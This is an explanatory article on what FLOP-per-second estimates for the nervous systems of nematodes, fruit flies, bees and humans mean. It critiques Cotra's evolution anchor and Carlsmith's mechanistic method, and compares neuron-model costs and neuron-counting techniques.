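# Neural computation per second of nematodes, insects and small vertebrates

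## What a FLOP-per-second figure for an animal means and what it is used for

An animal's nervous system combines signals from the senses and drives the muscles. To compare this work with a computer's, researchers usually express both in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Most estimates are for the human brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) finds figures from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible, where 1e13 means a 1 followed by 13 zeros.

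The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons (nerve cells). For the adult fruit fly, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the sites at which one neuron passes a chemical signal to another. It puts the mouse at about 70 million neurons. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) scaled up a FLOP-per-second figure for the nematode to estimate all the neural computation in the history of animals, and used that total to forecast when transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) might arrive.

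### Neurons do not perform FLOPs

A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that collect input, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries output. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged particles (ions) different inside and outside, which produces a voltage. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and a brief all-or-nothing pulse, called a spike or action potential, runs down the axon. When the spike reaches a synapse, it lets calcium into the end of the axon. The calcium triggers the release of a chemical, which drifts across a narrow gap to receptors on the next neuron and raises or lowers that neuron's voltage. Modellers often compress this sequence into one number per synapse, the synaptic weight, which is the expected size of the effect.

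A program can simulate the arrival of a spike by adding the connection's weight to a running total for the receiving neuron, which takes one or a few FLOPs. But many neurons in small animals, including most of those in *C. elegans*, do not rely on spikes. They use graded potentials, which are continuously varying voltages that control how much neurotransmitter the neuron releases from moment to moment. Some pairs of neurons also share gap junctions, electrical links through which current flows both ways. Other neurons release peptides that diffuse through the surrounding tissue and alter the activity of whole groups of cells. A program can simulate all of this too, but the amount of arithmetic it needs depends on how closely it follows the biology.

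A FLOP/s figure for an animal needs to specify what the FLOP/s would be enough to do. Carlsmith states that his estimates require only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could do the same tasks as the brain. They do not require the brain to perform operations like FLOPs, and nothing in the worm holds two numbers and multiplies them. He compares the problem to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. That question has no answer as it stands, but one can ask how many bricks would be enough for a bridge that does the same job. Studying the steel bridge may help answer this, but it will not reveal the smallest number of bricks that would be enough.

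### Three figures for one animal

The most natural reading of a FLOP/s figure for an animal is the behaviour-matching figure, which is the FLOP/s sufficient for a program to turn the animal's sensory input into the animal's actions by any method. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* gives a fair idea of the standard such a program would have to meet. A simulated worm should react as the real one would when poked or exposed to light, and it should keep acting like a worm without accumulating errors. No working example exists from which to measure the figure. In 2020 Carlsmith reported the view of Stephen Larson, who works on the worm-simulation project OpenWorm, that no model yet captured even half of the worm's behaviour. Models since then reproduce some basic behaviours but still don't match the worm.

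A simulation figure is easier to obtain. The modeller picks a level of detail and counts the arithmetic needed to run the equations at that level. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the long version of the survey cited above, compiles typical figures. An integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs and spikes at a threshold, takes about 4 to 40 FLOPs per simulated millisecond. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, whose equations follow the separate ion currents behind the voltage, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Modellers can add more detail by dividing each neuron into several compartments, each with its own currents.

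The remaining option is to count signalling events, normally spikes arriving at synapses. The count is a fact about the animal, but turning it into an event-based budget requires choosing how many FLOPs to assign to each event. One FLOP per event is a common choice.

Rough estimates for *C. elegans* differ by a factor of 200,000, depending on what is counted and how detailed the neuron model is. Cotra's count of 7,500 synapses gives 7,500 FLOP/s, assuming one event per synapse per second and one FLOP per event. Simulating the worm's 302 neurons with integrate-and-fire equations takes between 1.2 million and 12 million FLOP/s, not including synapses. Hodgkin-Huxley equations, at 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond for each neuron, take 300 million FLOP/s, or 1.5 billion with five such compartments per neuron.

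Much of the gap comes from how often a simulation updates its neurons. Most simulations advance in fixed time steps and update every neuron at every step, whether or not anything has happened to it. *FPGAFly* (2026), which simulates a fruit fly's 166,700-neuron central nervous system on a single reprogrammable chip, uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds. That makes 10,000 updates per neuron per second, or 1.7 billion in total, and the FLOP count also depends on how much arithmetic each update contains. A synapse that carries one spike per second is idle for nearly all of those steps. Zanichelli and colleagues accordingly find that counting synapse computations only when spikes arrive cuts the computing requirement by a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The rest of the gap comes from how much biological detail is simulated, which has no obvious limit. They note that an influential 2008 study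 by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave estimates for the human brain from 1e15 to 1e30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

The behaviour-matching figure has no fixed place in this ordering. It could be lower than the event-based budget if much of the signalling does not affect the animal's behaviour, or if a program can produce the same behaviour with fewer operations. It could be higher if a single event takes more than one addition to represent, or if peptides and gap junctions matter a good deal. A simulation known to reproduce the animal's behaviour would set an upper bound on the figure. For any other simulation, the FLOP-per-second figure measures only the computation needed to run its own equations.

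Figures for the same animal are easy to confuse, even within one project. The long version of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues puts the mouse brain at around 0.1 petaFLOP/s (1e14 FLOP/s), while their website gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, 50 to 100 times as much. Anyone quoting a figure for the mouse has to say which model and kind of budget it belongs to.

A FLOP/s figure, under any of these definitions, is not enough to determine which computer would be adequate. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are available as needed, but in practice they often run out before processing power does. *FPGAFly* had to compress the state of the fly's neurons because the uncompressed state needed 6.83 megabits and the chip's fast memory held 6.27.

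### Cotra's calculation

Cotra wrote her report in July 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. She wanted to know how much computation it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. No such model existed, so she took reference points from biology. A 2022 summary by the research organisation Epoch AI lists six of these "anchors". One is the computation a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32, one depends on the size of the human genome, and three scale up from the brain using trends in neural networks. The sixth, the evolution anchor, sets the training computation equal to all the computation in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. The reasoning is that natural selection was a search that eventually found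 human intelligence, and that human engineers might search about as efficiently.

Her estimate of that total is a product of three numbers:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals alive at a time × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP.

The time factor is the least controversial, and she rounds it freely. Because virtually all animals have neurons, she dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex-celled life, which an online database of such splits puts at about 6e8 years ago. That is 1.9e16 seconds, which she writes as 1e16, or only about 320 million years. A paragraph later she gives the same period as "~1 billion years", or 3.2e16 seconds. A few pages on, she has our ancestors collectively performing 3e24 FLOP every second, although her calculation gave 1e25. The lower number may come from spreading 1e41 FLOP over a billion years. These inconsistencies change the total by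 at most a factor of about three.

She takes her population figure from a blog post on how many wild animals of various kinds are alive today. The post estimates that there are between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes of all species, not just *C. elegans*, and she uses the middle of that range. She then assumes that the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has stayed similar throughout evolutionary history. She calls this likely but offers no evidence.

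The 1e4 FLOP/s is also an assumption. Cotra supports it only with a footnote giving *C. elegans* about 7,500 synapses, and she states no firing rate or number of FLOPs per event. She probably assumed one event per synapse per second at one FLOP each, then rounded 7,500 up to 10,000. This fits her figures for humans, 1e15 FLOP/s and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, which imply 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse. The nematode figure implies about 1.3, so she seems to use roughly the same FLOP/s per synapse for worms and people. She does not discuss whether this suits an animal that signals mostly without spikes.

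Cotra bases her estimate of the "average ancestor's" computation on population totals. Today's 1e21 nematodes, at 1e4 FLOP/s each, perform 1e25 FLOP/s in total. Seven billion humans, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, perform nearly as much, 7e24 FLOP/s. But humans have been numerous for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, whereas she assumes very small animals have always been abundant. She concludes that the average ancestor was probably tiny and did very little computing, and assigns it the nematode's figure. She uses "ancestor" loosely, since the calculation covers all animals alive at a time, most of which left no human descendants.

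This reasoning compares nematodes with humans and leaves out insects, crustaceans and fish. At one FLOP per synapse, a fruit fly with 50 million synapses performs 5,000 times as much computation as Cotra's nematode, so insects of that size would match the nematodes' total if there were one for every 5,000 worms. Her comparison does not show whether there are that many. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) says the anchor treats every animal except nematodes as a rounding error, which fairly describes the final multiplication. The same article misstates the total as 1e45 FLOP; Cotra's figure is 1e41.

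Her distribution around 1e41 spans many orders of magnitude and includes uncertainty about how much a nematode computes. She writes of the inputs, "I have not investigated these estimates very thoroughly", and she spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

A deeper problem is that Cotra's 1e4 looks like an event-based budget, but her purpose requires a figure defined differently. Rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating each animal well enough for selection to act on its behaviour, which calls for a behaviour-matching figure, or a simulation figure if nobody finds a shortcut. Cotra sees part of the problem, remarking that for early animals with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She also thinks engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways, such as using smaller populations,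 which would lower the total. She makes neither correction and treats the two as offsetting each other, which she calls "an easy fudge".

Nuño Sempere raises a related objection in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Neurons respond to stimuli, so a rerun of evolution would have to compute both the neurons and the environment that supplies the stimuli. He does not know how much this adds. He estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5e11 FLOP/s, and he mentions a weather-forecasting supercomputer that runs at 6e16 FLOP/s. Both are negligible beside the 1e25 FLOP/s that Cotra allots to the nematodes. But a weather model's grid is far coarser than the film of soil water in which a nematode lives, and simulating an environment fine enough for worms to evolve in could take far more computation than simulating the worms. The force of the objection therefore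 depends on how much of the environment selection requires, which nobody has worked out. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to estimate this and found it hard to make progress. They instead used the energy the Earth receives from the Sun to cap the total, and their draft gives upper bounds of 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. Both bounds convert energy into FLOPs at human rates, so they hold only if small animals get no more computation per joule than people do.

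Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% in her forecast. It serves mainly as a generous upper estimate, because she thought it about 90% likely that this much computation or less would be enough. The anchor has very little effect on the forecast's dates. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model's estimates barely change if every anchor is discarded except the one based on the human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days. It attributes most of the model's error to a different input, how quickly algorithms improve.

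## Choosing a formula: what the human-brain methods count

Most estimates of the human brain's computing power come from multiplying the number of synapses by spikes per second and by operations per spike. Cotra's nematode figure seems to come from the same formula. Carlsmith lists nine such estimates, made between 1989 and 2017, ranging from about 1e12 to 1e17 operations per second. They differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates, so a flaw in the basic approach would make all nine wrong.

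His own "mechanistic method" keeps the multiplication and adds the other things a simulated brain might need. It estimates the FLOP/s required to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. To decide how much detail is enough, he looks at the signals that pass between cells. A process inside a neuron can affect the animal's performance only if it changes what the neuron sends out. A program that gets every cell's outgoing signals right, given its incoming ones, can therefore skip or summarise the rest of the cell's chemistry. The formula has four terms:

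FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signals.

Carlsmith relies most on this method, but he also considers methods based on energy use, the function of single brain regions, and communication capacity.

### The four terms

Synaptic transmission, the effect of a spike on the receiving neuron, gets the usual product of synapses, firing rate and FLOPs per arriving spike.

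The human brain has about 1e11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, for a total of 1e14 to 1e15. Carlsmith uses a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, well below the 10 to 100 of many older estimates, mostly because spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that the energy available to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can sustain an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. He also found that at 1.8 per second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Electrode recordings often give higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells.

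Carlsmith's low estimate is one FLOP per spike, for adding the synaptic weight. No multiplication is needed because a spike either arrives or doesn't. One study estimates that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, compared with the 32 bits of a standard FLOP.

His high figure is 100 FLOPs per spike. A real synapse does not change the next neuron's voltage in one jump. Its channels open and close over some milliseconds, and the shape of that response can affect when the next neuron fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOPs for the response, and the rest of the 100 is a cushion. Synapses also release their neurotransmitter somewhat at random, but drawing a random number is cheap and most network models leave the randomness out. The two ends of the range are then:

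low: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s

high: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs = 1e17 FLOP/s

The estimates differ by four orders of magnitude. The synapse count and the firing rate each account for one, and the amount of computation assumed per spike accounts for the other two. That amount is a modelling choice and can't be measured in a brain.

Firing decisions determine whether and when a neuron spikes, given its inputs. The compute estimate for them is the number of neurons times the FLOP/s needed to model each one. Carlsmith allows 100 FLOP/s per neuron at the low end, enough for one very simple operation every 10 milliseconds, and 1 million at the high end, enough for a Hodgkin-Huxley model. For 1e11 neurons, this again gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

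Learning covers changes in synaptic weights, changes in the neurons' own electrical properties, and the growth and loss of connections. Nobody knows what rule the brain follows, so Carlsmith estimates the compute that some candidates would need. Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run the network. Many of the biological changes are slow or rare. In adult mice, for instance, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines (the small bumps where many synapses sit) appear or vanish over two weeks. Carlsmith settles on a range from less than 1 to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike, so learning adds at most another 1e17 FLOP/s. He considers this one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

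He adds nothing for any other signals. He accepts that some matter to behaviour, but doubts that they need more arithmetic than the first three terms already allow for. Neuropeptides, for example, act slowly, and a neuron may have to fire some 400 times to release one packet of them. The brain has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, so they would at most double the total if each needed as much computation as a neuron.

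Gap junctions are harder to dismiss because current flows through them all the time, so a program may have to update them at every time step. At 1,000 steps per second, one gap junction takes as much computation as 1,000 chemical synapses that each receive one spike per second. Carlsmith leaves gap junctions out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor in the human brain, and he lists them among the points he is least sure of.

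The terms in Carlsmith's estimate add up to about 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, which he rounds to 1e13 to 1e17. The range is not a confidence interval. He started with one FLOP per arriving spike, noticed that multiplying by 100 would cover most of the complications he had read about, and found that common neuron models gave similar figures. He thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and gives less than a 10% chance that it requires more than 1e21.

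### Charging by event or by time step

The synaptic term above is event-based, meaning that it counts computation per arriving spike. Carlsmith says that this choice is "doing a lot of work". The table shows how much the human numbers differ between counting one FLOP for every arriving spike and counting one for every time step.

| How the budget charges synapses | Charges per synapse per second | FLOP/s for 1e14 to 1e15 synapses |
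|---|---|---|
| Each arriving spike | 0.1 to 1 | 1e13 to 1e15 |
| Each 1-millisecond step | 1,000 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Each 0.1-millisecond step | 10,000 | 1e18 to 1e19 |

Every row describes the same brain. The ratio of a time-step estimate to an event-based one is the update rate divided by the firing rate, provided both assign the same amount of computation to each operation. The ratio is 1,000 for a neuron that is updated 1,000 times per second and fires once per second. It is 100,000 for a neuron that fires once every ten seconds and is simulated in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

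An event-based budget works only if an idle synapse needs no arithmetic. This is true when each spike has a single immediate effect and the synapse's weight stays fixed until the next spike, but not if the weight drifts between spikes or the program has to compute a response that unfolds over many steps. A synapse driven by a graded potential has no separate events to count. The time-step budget avoids these problems and doesn't require a firing rate, so it can be used for animals whose firing rates nobody has measured. However, its result depends on the length of the step, and halving the step doubles the FLOP/s even though the animal's activity hasn't changed.

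Simulators often mix the two. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, in a large cortical simulation from 2009, updated neurons at every step and synapses only when spikes arrived. Carlsmith's first two terms work the same way, and for a single neuron they come to

FLOP/s per neuron = (k × r × c) + (u × d),

where k is the number of synapses per neuron, r the firing rate, c the FLOPs per arriving spike, u the update rate and d the FLOPs per update of the neuron. Take 10,000 synapses, one spike per second and one FLOP per spike. The synapses then cost 10,000 FLOP/s. A neuron model that takes 13 FLOPs and runs 1,000 times a second costs 13,000. So the neuron costs slightly more than all its synapses together, even though they outnumber it 10,000 to one. With 1,000 synapses and 0.1 spikes per second, the synapses cost only 100 FLOP/s and the neuron model 130 times as much.

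It may be possible to count computation per event for neurons too. Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's project, suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over many steps and then work out all its spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar goes further and counts a firing decision only when the neuron fires, at 1,200 FLOPs each time. For 1e11 neurons firing once a second, this comes to 1.2e14 FLOP/s, compared with 1.2e17 FLOP/s for running the same model continuously.

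### What one neuron costs

*Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) provides the standard counts of the operations needed to simulate one millisecond of different neuron models. The table lists the main ones, along with a later deep network that needs many more operations.

| Model | FLOPs per millisecond | FLOP/s per neuron | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
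|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5,000 | Steady spiking that speeds up with stronger input | Bursts, delays, adaptation, shifting thresholds |
| Integrate-and-fire variants | 7 to 13 | 7,000 to 13,000 | One or more of those missing behaviours, depending on the variant | The remaining ones |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 13,000 | Firing patterns of all known types of cortical neuron | Separate ion currents, dendrites |
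| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1.2 million | The shape of each spike and the currents behind it | Dendrites |
| Deep network fitted to one cortical neuron | about 1e7 | about 1e10 | Spike times of a detailed simulated cell with dendrites | Learning, signals outside synapses |

The integrate-and-fire model has one variable, the voltage v. At each step, the program adds the input current and a constant to v and subtracts a leak proportional to v. This takes one multiplication and three additions or subtractions. Comparing v with the firing threshold brings the total to five operations. Izhikevich checked the models against 20 behaviors of real neurons, such as firing in bursts or slowing down under constant input. Integrate-and-fire reproduced very few of them. He considered it one of the worst models to use in simulations, unless the aim is to prove something mathematically.

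His own model adds a second variable, for the neuron's recovery after a spike, and a term in v squared. A modeller can produce any of the 20 behaviours by adjusting four parameters. The Hodgkin-Huxley model has four equations, one for the voltage and three for the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels. It can also show all 20 behaviours, and its parameters, unlike those of the models that need less computation, correspond to things an experimenter can measure in a cell.

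On these figures, a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes 92 times as many FLOPs per simulated second as an Izhikevich neuron. Each update takes about nine times as many FLOPs (120 against 13), and there are ten times as many updates, because Izhikevich ran Hodgkin-Huxley in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and his own model in steps of 1 millisecond.

Researchers disagree about whether Izhikevich's model is accurate at such long steps. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) describe three beliefs as widely accepted since the 2004 paper: that Hodgkin-Huxley takes a prohibitive amount of computation, that the Izhikevich model is as efficient as integrate-and-fire, and that it is more efficient than Hodgkin-Huxley. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, reached a different result. They solved all three models with three numerical methods and worked out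 how short the steps had to be for an accurate solution. Integrate-and-fire needed the least computation, and the other two needed about the same amount. This is plausible because the Izhikevich model, at 13 FLOPs per step, takes 1,300 FLOPs per millisecond in steps of 0.01 milliseconds, slightly more than the usual figure for Hodgkin-Huxley. Their comparison covers regular spiking only, but it is enough to make the factor of 92 unreliable and to show that a FLOP count per neuron means little without the step length and the required accuracy.

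### Dendrites and the deep network

The models whose operations Izhikevich counted treat the neuron as a single point. In a real neuron, inputs to the same dendritic branch can combine nonlinearly, and some dendrites produce their own spikes.

Carlsmith reports an argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, that nonlinear functions in the dendrites need not add many FLOPs. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them takes 1,000 FLOPs, and passing the sum through a nonlinear function takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead split among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, and the ten results are combined at the cell body, the total is 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more such functions than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

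The argument assumes a time-step budget, in which the program already processes all 1,000 inputs at every step. It is much weaker for an event-based budget. If each input carries one spike per second, only one spike arrives per millisecond on average, requiring one FLOP. Recomputing 100 branches every millisecond would then multiply the FLOP count by 100 or more.

The main evidence for a high compute estimate comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* by Beniaguev, Segev and London (final version 2021). They fed random input spikes to a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large cortical neuron with elaborate dendrites. They then trained artificial networks to predict the simulated cell's voltage and output spikes to the millisecond. In the 2020 version that Carlsmith discusses, the network needed seven layers with 128 channels each for a good fit.

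The size of the layers determines how much compute the network needs. The cell has 1,278 inputs, and each filter in the network spans 35 time steps, so the first layer performs 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiply-and-add operations per millisecond. The other six layers together perform 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million. The total is close to 1e7 per millisecond and 1e10 per second, or 2e10 FLOP/s if the multiplication and the addition count separately. For 1e11 neurons that is 2e21 FLOP/s, about 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

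Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which stay open for a long time and respond to the local voltage as well as to the neurotransmitter. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

They described their network as an upper bound and released the data so that others could look for smaller ones. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) found several, which they report in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. Their model of the neuron keeps a set of internal memories that fade at different speeds, and uses a small network to update them from the inputs. It was trained on the same data and had to reach the same score, 0.991, for separating milliseconds with a spike from those without (1 would be perfect). The original network needed about 10 million adjustable parameters to reach that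 score, a standard recurrent network called an LSTM needed 266,000, and the new model needed 53,000. A version that first added up neighbouring inputs, as a dendritic branch might, needed about 8,000.

These parameter counts can be roughly converted to FLOP/s. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, 8,000 parameters require about 16,000 FLOPs per millisecond, or 1.6e7 FLOP/s. The same rule gives about 2e10 FLOP/s for the original network, in line with the count above. The estimate for the same cell therefore fell by a factor of more than 1,000 within a few years. The lower estimate is still about 13 times that for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, and scaled to a whole human brain it gives 1.6e18 FLOP/s, again above Carlsmith's range.

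The smallest version relied on information about which inputs sit next to each other on the dendrites, and it did worse when Spieler and colleagues scrambled that order. All these networks also imitate a simulated cell, so if real pyramidal cells do something the simulation lacks, matching them could take more computation. Requiring a closer match to the simulation would also increase the computation needed.

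The computation needed to predict a neuron also doesn't measure how much useful work the neuron does. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do what the supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living pyramidal cell a task that their network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that this would work.

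In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks out of the 2023 neuron model and tested whether a fixed number of parameters is better used on many simple neurons or fewer complex ones. On two tasks, adding spoken digits and predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, the best networks were between the two extremes. When they quadrupled the number of parameters on the text task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memories each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. An intermediate design was also best when they fixed the FLOPs instead of the parameters.

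This matters for a behaviour-matching figure, because a program that doesn't have to copy the animal's neurons may produce the same behaviour with a different number of units of different complexity. It is also a weak reason to doubt that an estimate of computation per neuron from a large brain applies to a small one. The best complexity per neuron changed with the size of the budget, but these were artificial networks trained on human speech and text. Wiring matters too. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) reports experiments with the same kind of network in which each neuron keeps the same number of synapses and only their placement across the sensory input changes. As the title indicates, the value of a well-matched placement depends on how complex the neurons are. A formula that multiplies separate averages for synapses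 and neurons can't represent this interaction.

### How much detail is enough

Carlsmith's best guess is that a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron is more than the brain's tasks require. Simpler models have predicted the output of real and simulated neurons fairly well. In one study, a two-layer network accounted for 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed simulated pyramidal cell, and a one-layer network accounted for 82%. In the retina, a model that filters the image and applies one nonlinear function reached a correlation of 80% with the cells' real responses. Those responses agreed from trial to trial at only about 85% to 90%. But many of the successes with cortical cells come from experiments in a dish that inject current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites.

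Two of his examples come from invertebrates. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters produce the rhythms that drive its muscles, and one-compartment models of the Hodgkin-Huxley type reproduce those rhythms well. Very different settings of the model produce nearly the same rhythm, so the exact values don't seem to matter much. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, cautioned that most models fail to capture its smooth transitions between modes of operation. In the locust, a neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions appears to use the physics of its dendrites and cell body to multiply and take a logarithm. An integrate-and-fire model would not capture this, but if we knew what the neuron computes, we could program the same calculation directly in a handful of FLOPs.

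The locust example shows that the mechanistic method can overestimate when nobody knows what a part is for. Carlsmith applies the method to a computer chip to see how large the error could be. Nvidia's V100 has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. An investigator who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high, and nothing in the method would reveal the error. The method can also underestimate if the chosen level of detail leaves out something the system depends on.

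### What the formula assumes about the animal

The human inputs affect which term of the formula dominates as well as the size of the answer. A human neuron has thousands of synapses, so the synaptic term is large enough to rival the neuron-model term, and an estimate based on synapses alone is roughly right. In *C. elegans*, Cotra's figure gives only about 25 FLOP/s per neuron for synapses, while even the 13-FLOP neuron model requires 13,000 FLOP/s. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of neuron model, the part of the formula on which experts agree least.

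The low firing rate is also a mammalian figure, derived largely from the energy budget of the cortex. It makes event-based budgets much smaller than time-step ones. With 1-millisecond steps, raising the rate from 1 to 100 spikes per second shrinks the gap from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10. The formula also depends on neurons sending spikes. Most neurons in *C. elegans* use graded potentials instead, and Carlsmith notes that the light-sensing cells of the human retina do too.

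Finally, the formula applies one average firing rate and one average amount of computation to 1e11 neurons. With that many neurons, errors about individual cells can largely cancel out, and a model fitted to one pyramidal cell can represent many similar ones. One of Carlsmith's main reasons for thinking his range may be too high is that groups of neurons often carry the same information, perhaps to guard against noise. One study he cites found that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons follows only about ten independent variables. A digital program doesn't have that noise, so it might track those ten variables instead of every cell. A nervous system of 302 neurons, many of which have their own functions, has much less redundancy to remove.

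## Counting neurons and synapses and measuring firing rates

Both kinds of budget start from a count of neurons or synapses, and an event-based budget also needs a firing rate. The best neuron counts for small animals are probably accurate to within a factor of two. Synapse counts for a single species can differ by a factor of 100, mostly because researchers count different things. Firing rates are the least reliable input because they come from small, unrepresentative samples of cells.

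### Two ways to count neurons

The most detailed counts come from electron microscopes, which can show the thinnest branches of a neuron and the synapses on them. A team slices or mills a preserved brain into thousands of thin layers, photographs each one and aligns the images into a three-dimensional volume. Software traces every cell from layer to layer, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes FlyWire, the connectome of a whole adult fruit fly brain. It has 139,255 neurons and took about 33 person-years to correct.

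The quicker method is to dissolve the brain and count the nuclei, since a neuron normally has exactly one. The experimenter grinds the tissue in a detergent that breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole, then stirs the nuclei into a known volume of liquid. Counting the nuclei in a small sample under a microscope gives their density, and

neurons = nuclei per microlitre × total microlitres × share of nuclei that belong to neurons.

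We measure the last term using an antibody that sticks to a protein found in the nuclei of neurons but not of other cells. Biologists call this technique the isotropic fractionator. According to *All brains are made of this*, it gives results similar to those from counting cells in thin sections of tissue.

In the fruit fly, however, the two methods give different counts. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, dissolved fly brains in batches of three and estimated 199,380 neurons per brain, 43% more than FlyWire has. The gap is wider still if FlyWire's count excludes about 19,000 neurons, such as photoreceptors, that send fibres into the brain but have their nuclei outside it. That leaves about 120,000 neurons that the dissolving method could have counted. Most of the difference is in the central brain, the part between the two optic lobes that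 process vision. Raji and Potter estimated about 101,000 neurons there, whereas Dorkenwald and colleagues found 32,388 that lie wholly inside it.

The lower count is more credible. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, mapped a male fly's brain and ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. They detected 141,780 neuronal nuclei in the two combined, and 98.9% of those belonged to a neuron they had traced, so the brain alone cannot contain 199,380. Raji and Potter worked with only 10 microlitres of liquid, and any error in that volume causes a proportional error in the total. Pooling three brains cut the variation between their counts from 25% to 8%, but it would not remove an error common to all of them.

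Their mosquito estimates, between 218,000 and 226,000 neurons per brain in three species, may also be too high. If they overcounted mosquitoes by as much as they seem to have overcounted flies, the true figure is nearer 130,000.

Counting nuclei can also give a figure that is far too low. The smallest insects, such as parasitic wasps of the genus *Megaphragma*, have brains of about 10,000 cells or fewer. *Arthropod spatial cognition* mentions one wasp species in which only 215 brain neurons have a nucleus, so dissolving its brain and counting the nuclei would miss nearly all of its neurons.

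### Bees, ants and small vertebrates

Many writers say the honeybee has about a million neurons. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities, cites a 2001 review for a figure of 960,000 in its entry *Number of neurons in brain*. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 810,000 for a worker and 1.15 million for a male.

Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Supplementary material from Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera*, dissolved the brains of 32 species of bees, wasps and ants and counted cells of every kind. They estimated that the honeybee brain has 613,000 cells, with a standard deviation of 128,000. A post by albertcardona, *The honeybee brain hosts over 600,000 neurons*, gives this figure as a neuron count. If 90% of the cells are neurons, roughly the share that Raji and Potter found in flies, the honeybee has about 550,000 neurons.

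That total is hard to reconcile with older counts of the brain's parts. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives 430,000 neurons for the worker's optic lobes. *Analysis of Synaptic Microcircuits in the Mushroom Bodies of the Honeybee* gives about 368,000 Kenyon cells, the small neurons of the mushroom bodies, which insects use for learning and memory. These two groups alone add up to 798,000 neurons. Either the old section counts are too high or the new total is too low, so a fair range for now is 550,000 to 850,000.

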